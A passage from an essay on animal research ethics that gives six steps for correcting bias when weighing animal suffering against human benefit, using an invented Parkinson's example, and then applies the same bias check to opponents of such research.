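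A judge can organize her thinking to reduce the influence of the bias, but nobody has measured it precisely enough for her to correct her verdict for it exactly.

1. **Estimate the suffering before hearing about the benefit.** A vet who doesn't know what an experiment is for has less reason to call its effects moderate.
2. **Change the animal to one you have no use for.** If learning that an animal is clever would make you protect a tapir, it should also make you protect a pig.
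3. **Change who gains.** Imagine that the drug would cure monkeys instead of people. If you would no longer approve, ask whether the patients really have more at stake or whether you are only favouring your own side. If you would still approve, you may be discounting the victims whoever gains.
4. **Ask the right person whether animals are necessary.** A scientist who develops alternatives has a motive to find one, and the applicant for the grant has a motive not to. Hearing both is better than trusting either, or trusting a committee that knows little about the alternatives.
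5. **Work out how wrong you would have to be.** In the invented Parkinson's calculation, with failures included, the harm was 6,000 and the gain 40,000. A monkey's welfare would have to count nearly seven times as much as a person's to reverse that verdict, so a bias against monkeys can't explain it. If the research only brought the treatment forward by a year, the gain was 4,000, and the trade is justified only if a monkey's welfare counts for less than two-thirds of a person's. Someone whose instinct says one-tenth should ask whether she would still be confident of less than two-thirds after allowing for the bias.
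6. **Fix the level of protection in advance.** People who argue from rights can bend the rules too, by deciding how large a benefit must be to override a monkey's right only after they know how large this one is.

Opponents of the research need to correct for bias too. Britain's protection of dogs and horses, and the puppy study, suggest that people's feelings about harming an animal depend partly on how appealing they find it. Someone who opposes an experiment on dogs can check for this bias by asking whether she would object as strongly if it used rats. If she wouldn't, some of her objection comes from her fondness for dogs, and she can't fairly weigh that part against the patients' interests.
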